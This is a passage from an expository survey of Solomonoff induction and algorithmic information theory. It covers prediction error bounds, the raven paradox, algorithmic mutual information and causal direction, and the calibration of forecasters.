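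The infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors tend to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The bound also limits how often the forecasts can be far off. For the 1,000-bit source, leaving the constant aside, the expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, and by 0.01 or more, about 3.5 million. The total error on a given sequence is also unlikely to be far above the bound on its expected value. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, quotes a result for a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance. For this source, the expected total is at most about 693, and the chance that the total exceeds that bound by 10 is below 1%.

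For a computable sequence, where the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, the sum of the errors is finite, as is the sum of their squares. If M gives the right symbol probability p, the error is 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The sum of −ln p over the whole sequence is the total log loss in nats, which domination limits to k ln 2 plus a constant. With k = 1,000, the errors sum to at most about 693 plus the constant. Whenever M gives the right symbol a probability below one half, its log loss is more than one bit, so this can happen at most about 1,000 times.

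### No guarantee for the next symbol

Hutter points out that these bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs, so they guarantee nothing about the next forecast after a fixed number of observations. For example, a source might flip a fair coin 10¹⁰⁰ times and then print 0s forever. A short program describes this source, so the bound on total error is small, but the forecasts will still be close to one half when the 0s begin. Late errors can occur at any position that a short program can describe, which can be extremely far into the sequence.

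After a sequence of n 1s, M still assigns a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to constant factors, to the next symbol being 0, because a program that prints n 1s and then a 0 must contain a description of n. This probability is below 1/n for most n, but it is higher when n has a short description. A 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, an example from Rathmanner and Hutter.

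Hutter admits that this looks odd but partly defends it. Some processes do change at simple numbers. For example, many people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. People also rarely know how many observations came before, and averaging over the possible values of n smooths out the jumps. I think the second point is stronger, though it reduces the jumps without justifying them.

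Hutter gives a better bound for a predictor that has already seen informative data. The expected error still to come after n symbols is at most ln 2 times the sum of K(n) and the length of the shortest program for μ given the data so far, plus a constant. Suppose every observation is the same picture, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows about a million errors. After one picture, a short program can describe the source by repeating the picture just seen, so the new bound allows only a small constant number of errors.

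### From the next symbol to the whole future

All of this concerns forecasts one symbol ahead. Good short-range forecasts do not guarantee sensible beliefs about claims that cover the whole future, such as "all ravens are black".

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic example of a method that predicts the next case very well but gives a universal law zero probability. It assumes that each raven is black with the same unknown probability θ, and it spreads prior probability evenly over the values of θ from 0 to 1. If the first n ravens are all black, the next one is black with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which tends to 1 as n grows, and the next k are all black with probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 black ravens, this second probability is 99% for the next ten and 0.1% for the next million. It tends to zero as k grows, so the law that all ravens are black has probability zero.

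David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found the condition that closes this gap. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) describes their 1962 theorem as apparently the first general result about successful forecasters coming to agree. Suppose that every event with probability zero under M also has probability zero under μ. Then, with μ-probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to any event, including events about the infinite future, tends to zero as data arrive. Statisticians call this merging of opinions. Domination guarantees the condition for every computable μ. (M is only a semimeasure, so one first adds an extra symbol that marks the end of the output.)

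*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is also essentially necessary. Laplace's rule violates it when the true source produces only black ravens, because the infinite all-black sequence has probability 1 under the source but 0 under the rule.

Sterkenburg mentions a subjective reading of the theorem that assumes nothing about the true source. On this reading, anyone whose beliefs form a computable measure must be certain that M's forecasts will converge to theirs. Merging also underlies the reply, mentioned in the previous section, that the choice of reference machine matters less as data grow. A separate objection is that nobody can compute M, and the usual answer is that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that the two replies conflict, because such approximations do not always converge with each other.

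The theorems all hold with probability one, so they don't establish what happens on particular random sequences. They also sum errors over all symbols, so they don't show how fast the errors vanish on a chosen subset of symbols.

### Universal laws and zero priors

Hutter argues that Solomonoff's framework solves several puzzles that other Bayesian methods struggle with. One is the zero-prior problem, which affects Laplace's rule. Bayes's rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

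Some philosophers, including Patrick Maher, have tried to avoid the puzzle by noting that the number of ravens is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter use an example to show why this doesn't help much. If there are a million ravens and the first thousand observed are all black, the probability that all million are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. Yet scientists believe such laws after examining a far smaller share of the cases.

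A more effective remedy is to reserve some prior probability for the law itself. If half of the prior goes to θ = 1 and the rest is spread evenly, the probability of the law after n black ravens is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99% after a hundred. But one might also want to reserve probability for other values, such as θ = 0, one half for a fair coin, and one sixth for a fair die. Hutter gives a positive weight to every computable value, which the universal prior does automatically.

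If a computable source never produces a non-black raven, merging implies that the probability M assigns to "all ravens are black" tends to 1 with probability one. This holds however irregular the source is, so ornithologists need not sample ravens at random.

However, belief in the law rises very slowly as it approaches certainty. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that after t observations the remaining doubt is at least a constant times 2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the lowest Kolmogorov complexity of any number at or above t. The function m grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. Doubt remains because a short program can print black ravens until observation number 10^(10¹⁰) and then a white one, and people could never collect enough data to rule that program out.

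Hypotheses outside the mixture still get a prior of zero. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that a larger class would have the same problem. Suppose we allow every hypothesis that some second-order logic can describe. If an alien then claims to own a device that decides the truth of any statement in that logic, the claim gets probability zero, because the logic cannot define its own truth predicate. Most people would give the alien a small but positive chance of telling the truth.

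This omission does little harm to forecasting. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. No hypothesis in the mixture matches it exactly, but Laplace's rule is computable and learns the bias. Because M contains Laplace's rule, its log loss exceeds that of the rule by at most a constant, so M predicts the coin well.

### Old evidence and new hypotheses

Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts before Einstein's general relativity explained the difference. Most physicists regard this as strong evidence for general relativity. But in the standard Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability when someone learns it. Scientists already gave the shift a probability of 1 when the theory appeared, so conditioning on it would not change the theory's probability. A related puzzle is what prior to give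 a theory that nobody had thought of, especially if its inventor designed it to fit the known facts.

Hutter's solution is to give a theory H the prior weight 2^(−K(H)), regardless of when anyone thought of it or what they knew at the time, and then update that weight on all the data, old and new. Writing the data into a theory gives it no advantage, because the theory must then be at least about as complex as the data, and its prior weight is correspondingly low.

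To see the size of the penalty, suppose the data are 20 bits with no pattern. Program C, which copies random bits, takes 3 bits of code and needs 20 random bits to match the data, so its weight is 2^(−23). A theory that lists the data needs about 20 bits for the list, plus instructions for what to print afterwards, so it gains little or nothing over C. But if the data do have a pattern and a 12-bit program prints them, that program has 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times the weight of C, whether its author found it before or after seeing the data.

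That is a good answer to the charge of cheating, provided that the reference machine does not already contain the data. It is less help to someone who has just thought of a theory. In the toy mixture, the probability of another 1 after 00001 is 2/3. Someone then notices a 7-bit program that prints 00001 over and over. Its weight is 4 units, against 1 for B and 2 for C, and it predicts a 0 next. The probability of a 1 drops to 2/7, although no new data have arrived.

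M never makes such a jump because it includes every program from the start, but a person with a finite list of theories makes one every time they add a theory. Hutter's rule is useful here because it gives the new theory's weight, but K is uncomputable, so they have to estimate it from the length of the shortest version of the theory found so far.

The original example raises a deeper difficulty, because physicists had to work out what general relativity implied for Mercury as well as invent the theory. Someone may know a theory and the evidence without knowing that the theory implies the evidence, and discovering the link can reasonably change their mind. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. For this reason, *problem of old evidence*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, doubts that even a perfect measure of simplicity would fully solve the problem. M has no logical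 uncertainty, since its definition uses the complete output of every program.

The same entry notes that the remedy doesn't work for judging people. A newcomer to a forecasting site could claim that they would have predicted every past event correctly, and nobody can measure the newcomer's description length. The puzzle remains open outside Solomonoff's framework, and *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher, 2021) calls it a particularly difficult one for Bayesian confirmation theory.

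### Changing the parameters

Hutter's remaining claim is that the universal prior barely depends on how one describes the possibilities. Let θ be the fraction of black balls in an urn. Someone who spreads probability evenly over θ gives probability 1/4 to the hypothesis that θ is below 1/4. Someone who describes the urn by the square root of θ and spreads probability evenly over that gives the same hypothesis probability 1/2.

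The universal prior puts weight on individual computable values rather than intervals, and such a relabelling changes those weights by at most a constant factor, as the previous section explained. But a factor of 128 was enough to reverse a forecast in that section, so this independence from labelling is weaker than it sounds.

A prior can be exactly independent of the choice of parameter. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised one that gives the same answer whether we use θ or its square root. But because it is a density, it assigns probability zero to θ = 1, so no amount of evidence can confirm that all the balls are black.

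Regrouping is even harder to handle. A common family of rules adds α imaginary observations of each colour to the real ones and predicts from the resulting frequencies. Laplace's rule is the case α = 1 with two colours. If we start with black, white and coloured ravens and then merge the last two into "non-black", the merged group has 2α imaginary observations and black has α. The rule treats every grouping alike only if α is zero, but then, after a single black raven, it assigns probability 1 to the next one being black. A constant factor is acceptable by comparison. Hutter also mentions Peter Walley's alternative of using a set of priors instead of choosing one.

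### When a black raven counts against the law

The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that seeing an F that is also a G supports the hypothesis that all Fs are Gs. By this criterion, a black raven supports "all ravens are black", and a green apple supports "all non-black things are non-ravens". These two hypotheses are logically equivalent. Carl Hempel noticed the awkward consequence that, if equivalent hypotheses have the same evidence, a green apple also supports "all ravens are black".

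Leike and Hutter asked whether Solomonoff induction obeys Nicod's criterion. They represented each observation by one of four symbols: a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. The law H is the set of all sequences, finite or infinite, that contain no non-black raven. Both wordings of the law describe the same set, so equivalent hypotheses get the same support.

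Suppose that the data so far and the next observation all follow the law. The programs that fit the earlier data fall into five groups, and each letter in this table stands for the total weight of one group.

| | Prints the observed symbol next | Prints a different symbol next | Prints nothing more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never prints a non-black raven | H₊ | H₋ | S |
| Prints a non-black raven at some point | N₊ | N₋ | none |

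Before the observation, the odds in favour of the law are (H₊ + H₋ + S) to (N₊ + N₋). Afterwards only the first column survives, and the odds are H₊ to N₊. A little algebra shows that the odds fall exactly when

N₊ · (H₋ + S) > H₊ · N₋.

In words, an observation hurts the law if it eliminates too many of the law's own supporters.

Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which seeing a black raven as the first observation lowers the probability of the law that all ravens are black. Half of the prior goes to non-black non-ravens forever, a quarter to black ravens forever, and almost a quarter to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The small remainder goes to an ordinary universal distribution, which keeps the machine universal. The law starts with a probability of at least 75%. If the remainder is 1%, a black raven lowers this to at most 53%, because it rules out non-black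 non-ravens forever, the hypothesis that contributed most to the law's probability.

For any computable sequence that obeys the law and in which something other than a black raven appears infinitely often, every universal machine has a step at which seeing a black raven instead would have lowered belief in the law. By that step, M assigns probability close to 1 to both the sequence's pattern and the law. A black raven that breaks the pattern eliminates the programs that held most of the weight. Among the remaining programs, the share that later print a non-black raven never falls below some fixed level, so belief in the law drops from nearly 1 to a clearly lower value. The result holds with and without normalisation.

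Normalisation makes a difference when the data follow the pattern. Without it, belief in the law falls infinitely often on every computable sequence that obeys the law, even one that contains only black ravens. The cause is S, the weight of programs that stop printing. A program that has stopped without printing a non-black raven counts in favour of the law until the next observation eliminates that program.

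S matters only if many short programs stop at a step t when few programs print a wrong symbol. Printing a wrong symbol at exactly step t requires a description of t, so the programs that do this have a total weight of about 2^(−K(t)). A program that stops at t can be much shorter. Leike and Hutter describe one that starts at an easily described number n and prints the correct symbols one at a time. Before printing symbol number k, it searches for a description of k shorter than log₂ k bits. When it reaches a number t with no such description, the search never ends, so the program prints nothing more. The program doesn't need to contain a description of t, and its length is only K(n) plus a constant.

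As a rough example, let n be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes perhaps 20 bits to describe. Some number t between n and 4n has no description shorter than about 1,000 bits. Ignoring constant factors, S and N₊ are both at least about 10⁻⁶ at step t, so their product is at least 10⁻¹², while H₊ · N₋ is around 10⁻³⁰¹. Belief in the law therefore falls at that step, although such falls must become smaller and smaller because belief tends to 1.

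With normalisation, S is zero and the odds fall only if N₊ · H₋ exceeds H₊ · N₋. On a computable sequence, H₋ and N₋ both stay within constant factors of 2^(−K(t)), H₊ stays above a fixed positive level, and N₊ tends to zero. After some point, therefore, the inequality never holds again, and every further observation raises belief in the law. The infinitely many violations come from counting a stream that ends as a success for the law, which is a questionable choice. The surprising black raven is a more serious counterexample to Nicod's criterion because it survives normalisation. Leike and Hutter insert such ravens repeatedly to construct an uncomputable sequence on which normalised belief falls infinitely often. They have no general answer for random data. If the three permitted symbols are equally likely, the two products shrink at the same rate, and whether belief rises or falls at each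 step depends on the machine and on chance.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion, not Solomonoff induction, is at fault. They cite an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. A second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times more likely to be a black raven in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable at first, drawing a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%. They add that a black raven in a friend's collection of atypical objects would hardly persuade anyone that ravens are usually black.

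These examples refute the criterion as a rule for every situation. But *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) reports that Hempel wanted to judge it without any background information, and Good's example supplies a good deal. The same paper argues that one can refute any rule of induction if background knowledge is unrestricted. The theorem about surprising ravens doesn't settle Hempel's version either, since it applies only after a long history of observations. Solomonoff induction comes closest to having no background at its first observation, where the answer depends on the reference machine. On the machine that Leike and Hutter built, the first black raven counts against the law, but one can just as easily build a machine on which it counts in favour.

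## Shared information and common causes

Program length can be used to measure how much information one object contains about another. This measure makes two principles about evidence exact: processing data cannot create information about something else, and a strong enough resemblance between two things calls for a causal explanation.

### Bits in common

Let K(y | z) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs y when the reference machine can also read z, and let x* be the shortest program for x. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

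I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y | x*),

the number of bits that x* saves in describing y. Up to an additive constant, it equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair, so x reveals as much about y as y does about x. The definition uses x* because x* also gives the number K(x), which no program can compute from x in general. With plain x, the symmetry would hold only up to a logarithmic term.

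Suppose that x is a file of 1,000 fair coin flips, so its complexity is almost certainly close to 1,000 bits. If y is a copy of x, a program that prints x needs only a short extra instruction to print it twice, so x and y share about 1,000 bits. If y comes from another 1,000 flips, the pair takes about 2,000 bits. The only saving is perhaps 10 to 20 bits, because a program for the pair has to specify the length, 1,000, only once. If the machine is given the length, an inequality in Gács's notes implies that the chance of sharing more than k bits, beyond a constant, is below 2^(−k). For 30 bits, that is less than one in a billion.

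Mutual information also has a probabilistic reading. Let m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), which is the counterpart of M for finished objects. Up to a constant factor,

2^(I(x : y)) = m(x, y) / (m(x) · m(y)).

The numerator is roughly the probability that one random program prints both x and y, and the denominator is roughly the probability that two separate random programs print x and y. Claude Shannon's older mutual information is an average over a probability distribution on pairs, while the algorithmic version applies to two particular files.

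### Processing adds nothing

Shannon's theory contains a data processing inequality, which Bédard proves in a few lines. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z has no more mutual information with X than Y has. Levin (1984, reposted in 2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proved a counterpart for individual strings. For any computable function f,

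I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c,

where c depends on f but not on the strings. Levin compares this to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

One might hope to do better with random bits, since a lucky guess can contain anything. Suppose that z comes from a computable distribution φ. Levin's second inequality is

Σ φ(z) · 2^(I((x, z) : y)) ≤ c · 2^(I(x : y)), summed over all z.

It follows that z adds more than k bits, beyond a constant, with probability at most 2^(−k). The proof uses domination. Each term on the left is φ(z) · m(x, y, z) / (m(x, z) · m(y)). Up to constant factors, φ(z) is at most m(z) and m(x, z) is at least m(x) · m(z), so each term is at most a constant times m(x, y, z) / (m(x) · m(y)). Summing m(x, y, z) over z gives at most a constant times m(x, y), so the whole left-hand side is at most a constant times m(x, y) / (m(x) · m(y)), which is the right-hand side.

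For example, a random guess at a 1,000-bit file gets the first k bits right with probability 2^(−k). The match shortens the file's description by at most k bits, which multiplies 2^I by at most 2^k and so at most cancels the factor of 2^(−k). Describing where the match ends takes another K(k) bits, which keeps the sum of probability times 2^I over all k finite.

Ebtekar and colleagues proved a version for their oracle setting, in which q holds the background information and I(p : x | q) is the log loss on x that adding p would save. (Unlike I(x : y), this measure is not symmetric.) Suppose a program r of |r| bits reads q and a stream of coin flips, and prints an infinite string p. Then for every x, averaging over the coin flips,

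E[I(p : x | q)] ≤ log₂ E[2^(I(p : x | q))] ≤ |r| + c.

The random input that defines M_q has probability 2^(−|r|−c) of starting with code that runs r on some of the coin flips to produce p, then uses p and q together as the oracle for the rest of the input. So M_q(x) is at least 2^(−|r|−c) times the average of M_pq(x), and dividing by M_q(x) gives the second inequality. Randomisation doesn't help because M_q already averages over all the coin flips that r could use. If r has 20 bits, the chance that p holds more than 30 bits about x, beyond the constant, is below one in a thousand.

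A longer r does not help either unless it contains relevant data, because Ebtekar and colleagues also bound the average by the information r contains about x. It is therefore hard to escape the oracle regret bound by designing a better rival.

These results ignore computing time. A short program can factor any number, so a number's prime factors contain almost no information beyond the number itself, even if finding them would take centuries.

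Levin also uses conservation to support a claim about the physical world, the Independence Postulate. It concerns a sequence that someone can point to, such as the library of all mathematical publications, and a sequence that is defined mathematically but need not be computable, such as the list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰ symbols. Under the postulate, the two share fewer bits than it takes to point to the first and define the second. If physical processes only combine computation and chance, they cannot supply more shared information than that. Levin calls this a postulate rather than a theorem because the premise about physics is an assumption.

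### Resemblance and a common past

In the conservation theorems, x is fixed before the coin flips. A copy of p made afterwards shares every bit with p, but p has influenced the copy. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed, more generally, that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or a third causes both. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, extended this principle to single objects. If I(x : y) is well above zero, then x influenced y, y influenced x, or something else influenced both.

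For more than two objects, they draw a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. Their algorithmic Markov condition requires that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, each string shares no further information with any string that is not among its direct or indirect effects. An equivalent requirement is that

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*),

up to a constant, where paⱼ* is the shortest description of the direct causes of xⱼ. In other words, the shortest way to describe everything is to describe how each string arises from its causes.

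For example, let z be a text of 1,000 random bits. Two people copy it, and each adds 100 random bits of their own, giving x and y. Ignoring constants, the three strings together have complexity 1,200.

| Proposed graph | Sum of complexities | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z → x and z → y | 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200 | Accepted |
| x → z → y | 1,100 + 0 + 100 = 1,200 | Accepted |
| x → z ← y | 1,100 + 1,100 + 0 = 2,200 | Rejected |
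| No arrows | 1,000 + 1,100 + 1,100 = 3,200 | Rejected |

The condition shows that x and y are related and that z accounts for the relation, but not that z came first, since someone could have made z by deleting the end of x. The statistical version has the same limitation.

Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model of causation in which a short program computes each string from its direct causes and its own extra input. The extra inputs are independent of one another. Processing cannot create shared information, so any information the strings share must come through the arrows of the causal graph.

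Algorithmic mutual information has the clearest advantage over statistics when there is only one observation. Suppose two random-looking strings of 1,000 bits are identical. If each position counts as a separate draw of a pair of bits, a statistical test finds overwhelming dependence. If the two strings count as a single draw, the test cannot detect dependence, because the data fit a distribution that always produces this exact pair. Under that distribution, the strings are statistically independent because neither ever varies. Algorithmic mutual information is about 1,000 bits in both cases. In the second case, the causal link may be in the design of the devices that produced the strings, perhaps because the same engineer built both.

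A long match between two strings is not enough to show that they have a common cause. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 bits, beginning 110010010000111111. These are the binary digits of π, which a short program can print, so the strings share little information, and the two people could easily have chosen them independently, without colluding.

Measures of shared information should also account for background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people have much in common because both are human. To test whether two people are close relatives, one should measure the information their genomes share given a description of what human genomes have in common. The two random files raised the same problem on a smaller scale because they had the same length.

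### Finding the direction

Two observations are sometimes enough to reveal which variable is the cause. Suppose a source always sends the same random 1,000-bit string, and a machine cuts 100 bits off one end or the other at random. In two runs the inputs x₁ and x₂ are identical, and half the time the outputs y₁ and y₂ have lost opposite ends. In that case, if the y strings had caused the x strings, a machine would have made x₂ from y₂, and given y₂, the strings x₂ and y₁ should have nothing more in common. But x₂ and y₁ share the 100 bits that y₂ lacks, so Janzing and Schölkopf's condition rules this direction out. The true direction passes the corresponding test.

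For ordinary statistical data, they add a further postulate, which they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx: the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect shares no information with the distribution of the cause. If X causes Y, then up to a constant

K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).

If one device generates values of X and another turns them into values of Y, a resemblance between their designs would need its own causal explanation.

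Suppose a fair coin sets a switch X to +1 or −1, and a meter reading Y follows a bell curve of width σ centred on μ + λX. The distribution of X is trivial to describe, and describing how Y depends on X takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ. If each number takes 20 bits, the total is 60 bits.

In the reverse direction, a source would produce readings with two humps, and describing their distribution already takes all three numbers. A second device would then set the switch from the reading. For the joint distribution to still consist of two bell curves, the probability of +1 would have to rise along an S-shaped curve centred at μ, with steepness proportional to λ/σ². If the centre and steepness also take 20 bits each, the separate descriptions total 100 bits, although the joint distribution still needs only 60. The extra 40 bits measure an unexplained coincidence between the devices.

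The postulate implies that the true direction never has a larger total than the reverse, up to a constant. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* starts from this inequality.

That 2026 paper treats independent mechanisms as a basic assumption of all causal discovery from observation. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the total for the reverse direction is at most twice the total for the true direction, again up to a constant, because both parts of the reverse total can be computed from the joint distribution. They also construct cases that reach this limit. If neither direction satisfies the postulate, they reject both and suspect a hidden common cause, biased data selection or a causal loop.

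### Compressors, constants and postulates

Algorithms can approximate K only from above. They can't approximate mutual information even from above, because subtracting one upper bound from another can give a result that is too high or too low. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that it is impossible to prove either dependence or independence.

Practical compressors can both overestimate and underestimate shared information. An ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, so it counts two copies of the same 1,000 bits of π as sharing 1,000 bits of information, when they share very few. A million-bit file and its encrypted version share nearly all their information, because the cipher's code and a 128-bit key are enough to produce the second from the first. A compressor that cannot find the key will detect none of this shared information.

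Methods for finding causal direction usually replace K with minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to specify a model from a chosen family plus the bits needed to specify the data given that model. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) points out that this leaves another problem, because researchers usually have only a sample and don't know the true distribution. Janzing and Schölkopf doubt that comparing such description lengths follows from their condition. The same x-values affect the estimates of both P(X) and P(Y | X), so the estimates may be dependent even if the mechanisms are not. They propose estimating the mechanism from a subsample that reveals little about how often each x-value occurs in the full data.

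Short strings are also difficult, because the additive constants in the theorems can easily be larger than the information the strings share. Two witnesses who give the same four-digit number, for example, share at most about 13 bits. The choice of reference machine can also determine whether strings count as dependent, because on a machine with a particular random string built in, two copies of that string share almost no information. Janzing and Schölkopf set no threshold for significant dependence. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), which studies self-reproducing patterns on grids of simple cells, counts strings as independent if they share at most k bits, and tracks how the errors add up over the steps of an argument. This makes the claims precise but leaves open how to choose k.

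The step from description to causation rests on the postulate that mechanisms are independent. Janzing and Schölkopf treat this independence as a first principle. They argue that it would be circular to justify it by saying that any resemblance between mechanisms would need a common cause, because they derived the common-cause principle from a model that already assumes independent mechanisms. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) likewise calls independence an additional conjecture about how nature is organised.

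The conjecture fails for a stationary time series because the same rule produces every step, which makes the mechanisms identical. Comparing the complexities of the forward and backward rules doesn't reveal the direction of time either. If the forward rule has a unique stationary distribution, it determines the backward rule, so the backward rule can be more complex by at most a constant. But when a random walk from a fixed starting point is reversed, its initial distribution and transition rule both depend on that starting point, and this shared information counts against the reversed direction.

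## Calibration and prediction on selected data

We can test a forecaster's probabilities without knowing what process produces the data, by comparing them with how often the predicted events happen. For example, if a forecaster gives a probability of snow each day for ten days, we can compare the average of those probabilities with the fraction of days on which it snowed.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
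| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Snow | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Snow fell on four of the five days with a forecast of 0.8 and on one of the five days with a forecast of 0.2. This agreement between probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, gives the usual definition for an infinite sequence of forecasts. The discrepancy on each day is the outcome (1 for snow, 0 for no snow) minus the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every interval of probabilities, the mean discrepancy on the days with forecasts in that interval tends to zero as the number of such days grows.

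If the ten-day pattern repeats forever, the forecaster is calibrated in this sense, even though the forecasts for every fifth day average 0.5 and snow never falls on those days. Someone who forecast 0.5 every day would also be calibrated, because snow falls on half of all days. So a forecaster can pass this test while missing an obvious pattern.

Philip Dawid proposed a stronger test in the 1980s, which Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, states in terms of selection rules. A selection rule decides whether to include a day in the test, using only the past data and the forecast for that day. It can't use the day's outcome, because the rule "days on which it snows" would then refute every forecast below 1. A forecaster is calibrated with respect to a rule if the mean discrepancy on the selected days tends to zero, or if the rule selects only finitely many days. Dawid's test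 requires calibration with respect to every computable selection rule. "Every fifth day" is a computable rule, and the forecaster in the example is not calibrated with respect to it, since the mean discrepancy on those days is −0.5.

### Why Bayesians expect to pass

Dawid proved that every Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing all these tests. The theorem covers anyone who starts with a probability measure over infinite sequences and forecasts by conditioning it on the data so far.

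To see why, suppose the forecast for a day is p. According to the forecaster, the discrepancy will be 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is zero. Selection uses only information available beforehand, so the expected value is still zero on selected days. Each discrepancy has a variance of at most 1/4, and discrepancies on different days are uncorrelated. The mean over N selected days therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.005 for 10,000 days. By the law of large numbers, the mean tends to zero with probability one as N grows. There are only countably many computable selection rules, so the sequences on which this fails for at least one rule have total probability zero.

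All these probabilities are the forecaster's own. Someone who is sure that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time will be equally sure, wrongly, that they are calibrated. The theorem implies that Bayesians can't consistently expect to be miscalibrated, which is much weaker than implying that they are calibrated.

### A sequence that contradicts every forecast

David Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that no forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence. For any method, suppose it snows exactly when the forecast p is below 0.5. Two selection rules are enough to show the failure, one picking the days with forecasts below 0.5 and the other picking the rest. It snows on every day the first rule picks, so the discrepancy is 1 − p, which is more than 0.5. It never snows on the days the second rule picks, so the discrepancy is −p, which is −0.5 or less. At least one rule picks infinitely many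 days, and the mean discrepancy on those days stays at least 0.5 away from zero.

Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s ones in n symbols, gives a simple example. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. The next forecasts are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, so the next symbols are 1, 0 and 1, and the contradicting sequence is 010101… The forecasts approach 1/2, which is also the overall frequency of 1s, so they pass a test on the whole sequence. But the next symbol is always 0 when the forecast is 1/2 and always 1 when it is lower.

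Putnam used this construction against Carnap. It doesn't conflict with Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gives the contradicting sequence probability zero. The construction also works against M's normalised forecasts, but the resulting sequence is not computable, so M can still learn every computable sequence.

### Forecasts drawn at random

The adversary in this proof must know each forecast before choosing the outcome. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can defeat it by drawing the forecast at random, so that the adversary knows the odds of the draw but not its result. For any margin Δ, they found a method whose calibration error on any sequence is at most Δ with probability tending to one. Sham Kakade and Foster later showed that the forecaster needs very little randomness, since it can compute a deterministic forecast and then randomly round it up or down.

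Suppose a method rounds forecasts near 0.5 to 0.49 or 0.51 by tossing a coin. The 0.51 days are then a random half of the days with rounded forecasts, so snow falls about equally often in both halves. The adversary can no longer make it snow on every 0.49 day and on no 0.51 day. The adversary can still make it snow on far more or far fewer than half of these days, but then the method moves its forecasts.

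V'yugin retells a more general proof by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer. A sceptic bets against the forecaster by naming a stake S(p) for each possible forecast p, and wins S(p) times the discrepancy between the outcome and p. If the forecaster knew the probability q with which the adversary would choose snow, forecasting q would make the sceptic's expected gain zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster can therefore randomise to keep the expected gain below any chosen positive amount, however small, whichever outcome the adversary picks. This strategy prevents the sceptic from growing rich without limit, which the right stakes would make possible if the forecasts were persistently miscalibrated.

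However, these forecasters know nothing about the weather, so their success makes calibration weaker evidence of knowledge. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, describes a generalisation by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test reaches a verdict in finite time, and someone who knew the true probabilities would pass it with probability 1 − ε whatever those probabilities were, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability 1 − ε. Lance Fortnow and Vohra gave evidence that the ignorant strategy can take impractically long to compute even when the test is quick, so some tests may still expose ignorant forecasters with limited computing time. Drucker adds that an ignorant forecaster who is free to choose p, N and when to speak can make a single claim of the form "a fraction p of the next N bits will be 1s" that is almost certain to be nearly right,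 whatever the sequence.

Randomised forecasting also has limits. V'yugin shows that the rounding must keep getting finer. If all forecasts lie on a grid with spacing Δ, the adversary can choose no snow whenever a forecast above 0.5 is more likely than not, and snow otherwise. Then the total discrepancy for either the forecasts above 0.5 or the remaining ones, divided by the number of all days so far, keeps returning to roughly Δ/4 or more. For forecasts in whole percentages, Δ/4 is only 0.0025, so this limit has little practical importance.

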